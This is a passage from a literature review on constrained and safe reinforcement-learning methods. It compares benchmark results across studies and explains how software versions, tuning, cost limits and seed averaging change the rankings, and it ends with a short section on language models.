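Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, came closest to including a lexicographic method in a broad benchmark. They tested seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds. One of the methods, CRPO, takes a step to improve reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and otherwise a step to reduce cost. A thresholded lexicographic order would choose each update in the same way, although they don't classify CRPO as lexicographic. The other methods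 included a fixed weight on cost, P3O, FOCOPS, and multipliers with and without PID control.

No method was best on every task. On the two harder levels, only PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on every task.

Smaller studies have made some of the missing comparisons. Skalse and colleagues compared lexicographic methods with constrained ones on three tasks, and Wen and Topcu compared a population search with CPO. No study appears to have run all five families on the same tasks with the same limit. Combining results from separate studies is a poor substitute, because the same method can get quite different results from one study to another.

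### Why results differ between studies

On PointGoal with a limit of 25, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by 50 per cent and PCPO finished 18 per cent below it. In the CSPO comparison, PPO-Lagrangian finished 12 per cent below the limit and PCPO exceeded it by 8 per cent. The two studies therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which method stays within the limit.

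Differences in software can be enough to cause this. Ji and colleagues compared their version of TRPO-Lagrangian with two earlier ones on a simulated humanoid task. Their version and one of the earlier ones both earned about 70 per cent of PPO's reward, but theirs had a cost of 2.4 times the limit, while the earlier one had a cost of 0.8 times the limit.

Tuning also affects the results, and researchers often tune their own method more. Belouadah and colleagues used one α for navigation and another for speed-limit tasks, but listed a single setting for each older method. Their tests show that PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. In their study, PID control reached a reward of only 6.4 on PointGoal. Spoor and colleagues got almost four times that with different settings and longer training, though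 PID control exceeded the constraint limit.

*SteinGate* (2026), which introduces another new method, reports that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit, contrary to the Safety Gym result. CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium were not designed to promote a new training method, so their rankings are easier to trust. Tomilin and colleagues also tuned the settings of every method they tested.

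Most benchmarks use one limit per task, and Spoor and colleagues showed that the ranking can change with the limit. Very low limits are a particular problem for multipliers. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared its method with ten others at a limit of zero. Cost can't fall below zero, so at that limit a plain multiplier can rise but never fall, and any violation early in training leaves a permanent penalty. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both did poorly with small limits, so the researchers raised the limit to 0.5. In two simple environments, CPO then learned the best policy at roughly the permitted cost, but PPO-Lagrangian didn't converge. Both failed in four others. The researchers, who stopped training after a million steps, suspected that the multiplier was adjusting too slowly.

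Averages can hide runs that break the limit. In one test from *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), three seeds of CPO finished with almost identical rewards but costs of 64, 32 and 17. The average cost of 38 would satisfy a limit of 40, even though one of the three policies far exceeded it.

The CSPO comparison reports interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If five seeds finished at 24, 24, 24, 24 and 80, the ordinary mean would be about 35 but the interquartile mean would be 24. This reduces the influence of unlucky runs on a ranking, but a developer deciding whether a method is safe needs to know about those runs. Reporting the share of seeds that met the limit would reveal them.

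### Language models

Comparisons on language models cover fewer families of methods. Pandit and colleagues compared a learned multiplier with a rectified penalty, using the same cost model for both, and Girgis and colleagues compared learned multipliers with fixed weights. Neither study included projection, a lexicographic order or a population search.

A comparison like Safety Gym's would have to run projection methods and evolution strategies with a cost limit, which researchers have rarely done on language models. Every method would also need the same starting model, cost model, limit and number of sampled answers, and a separate judge of harm would have to check the results.
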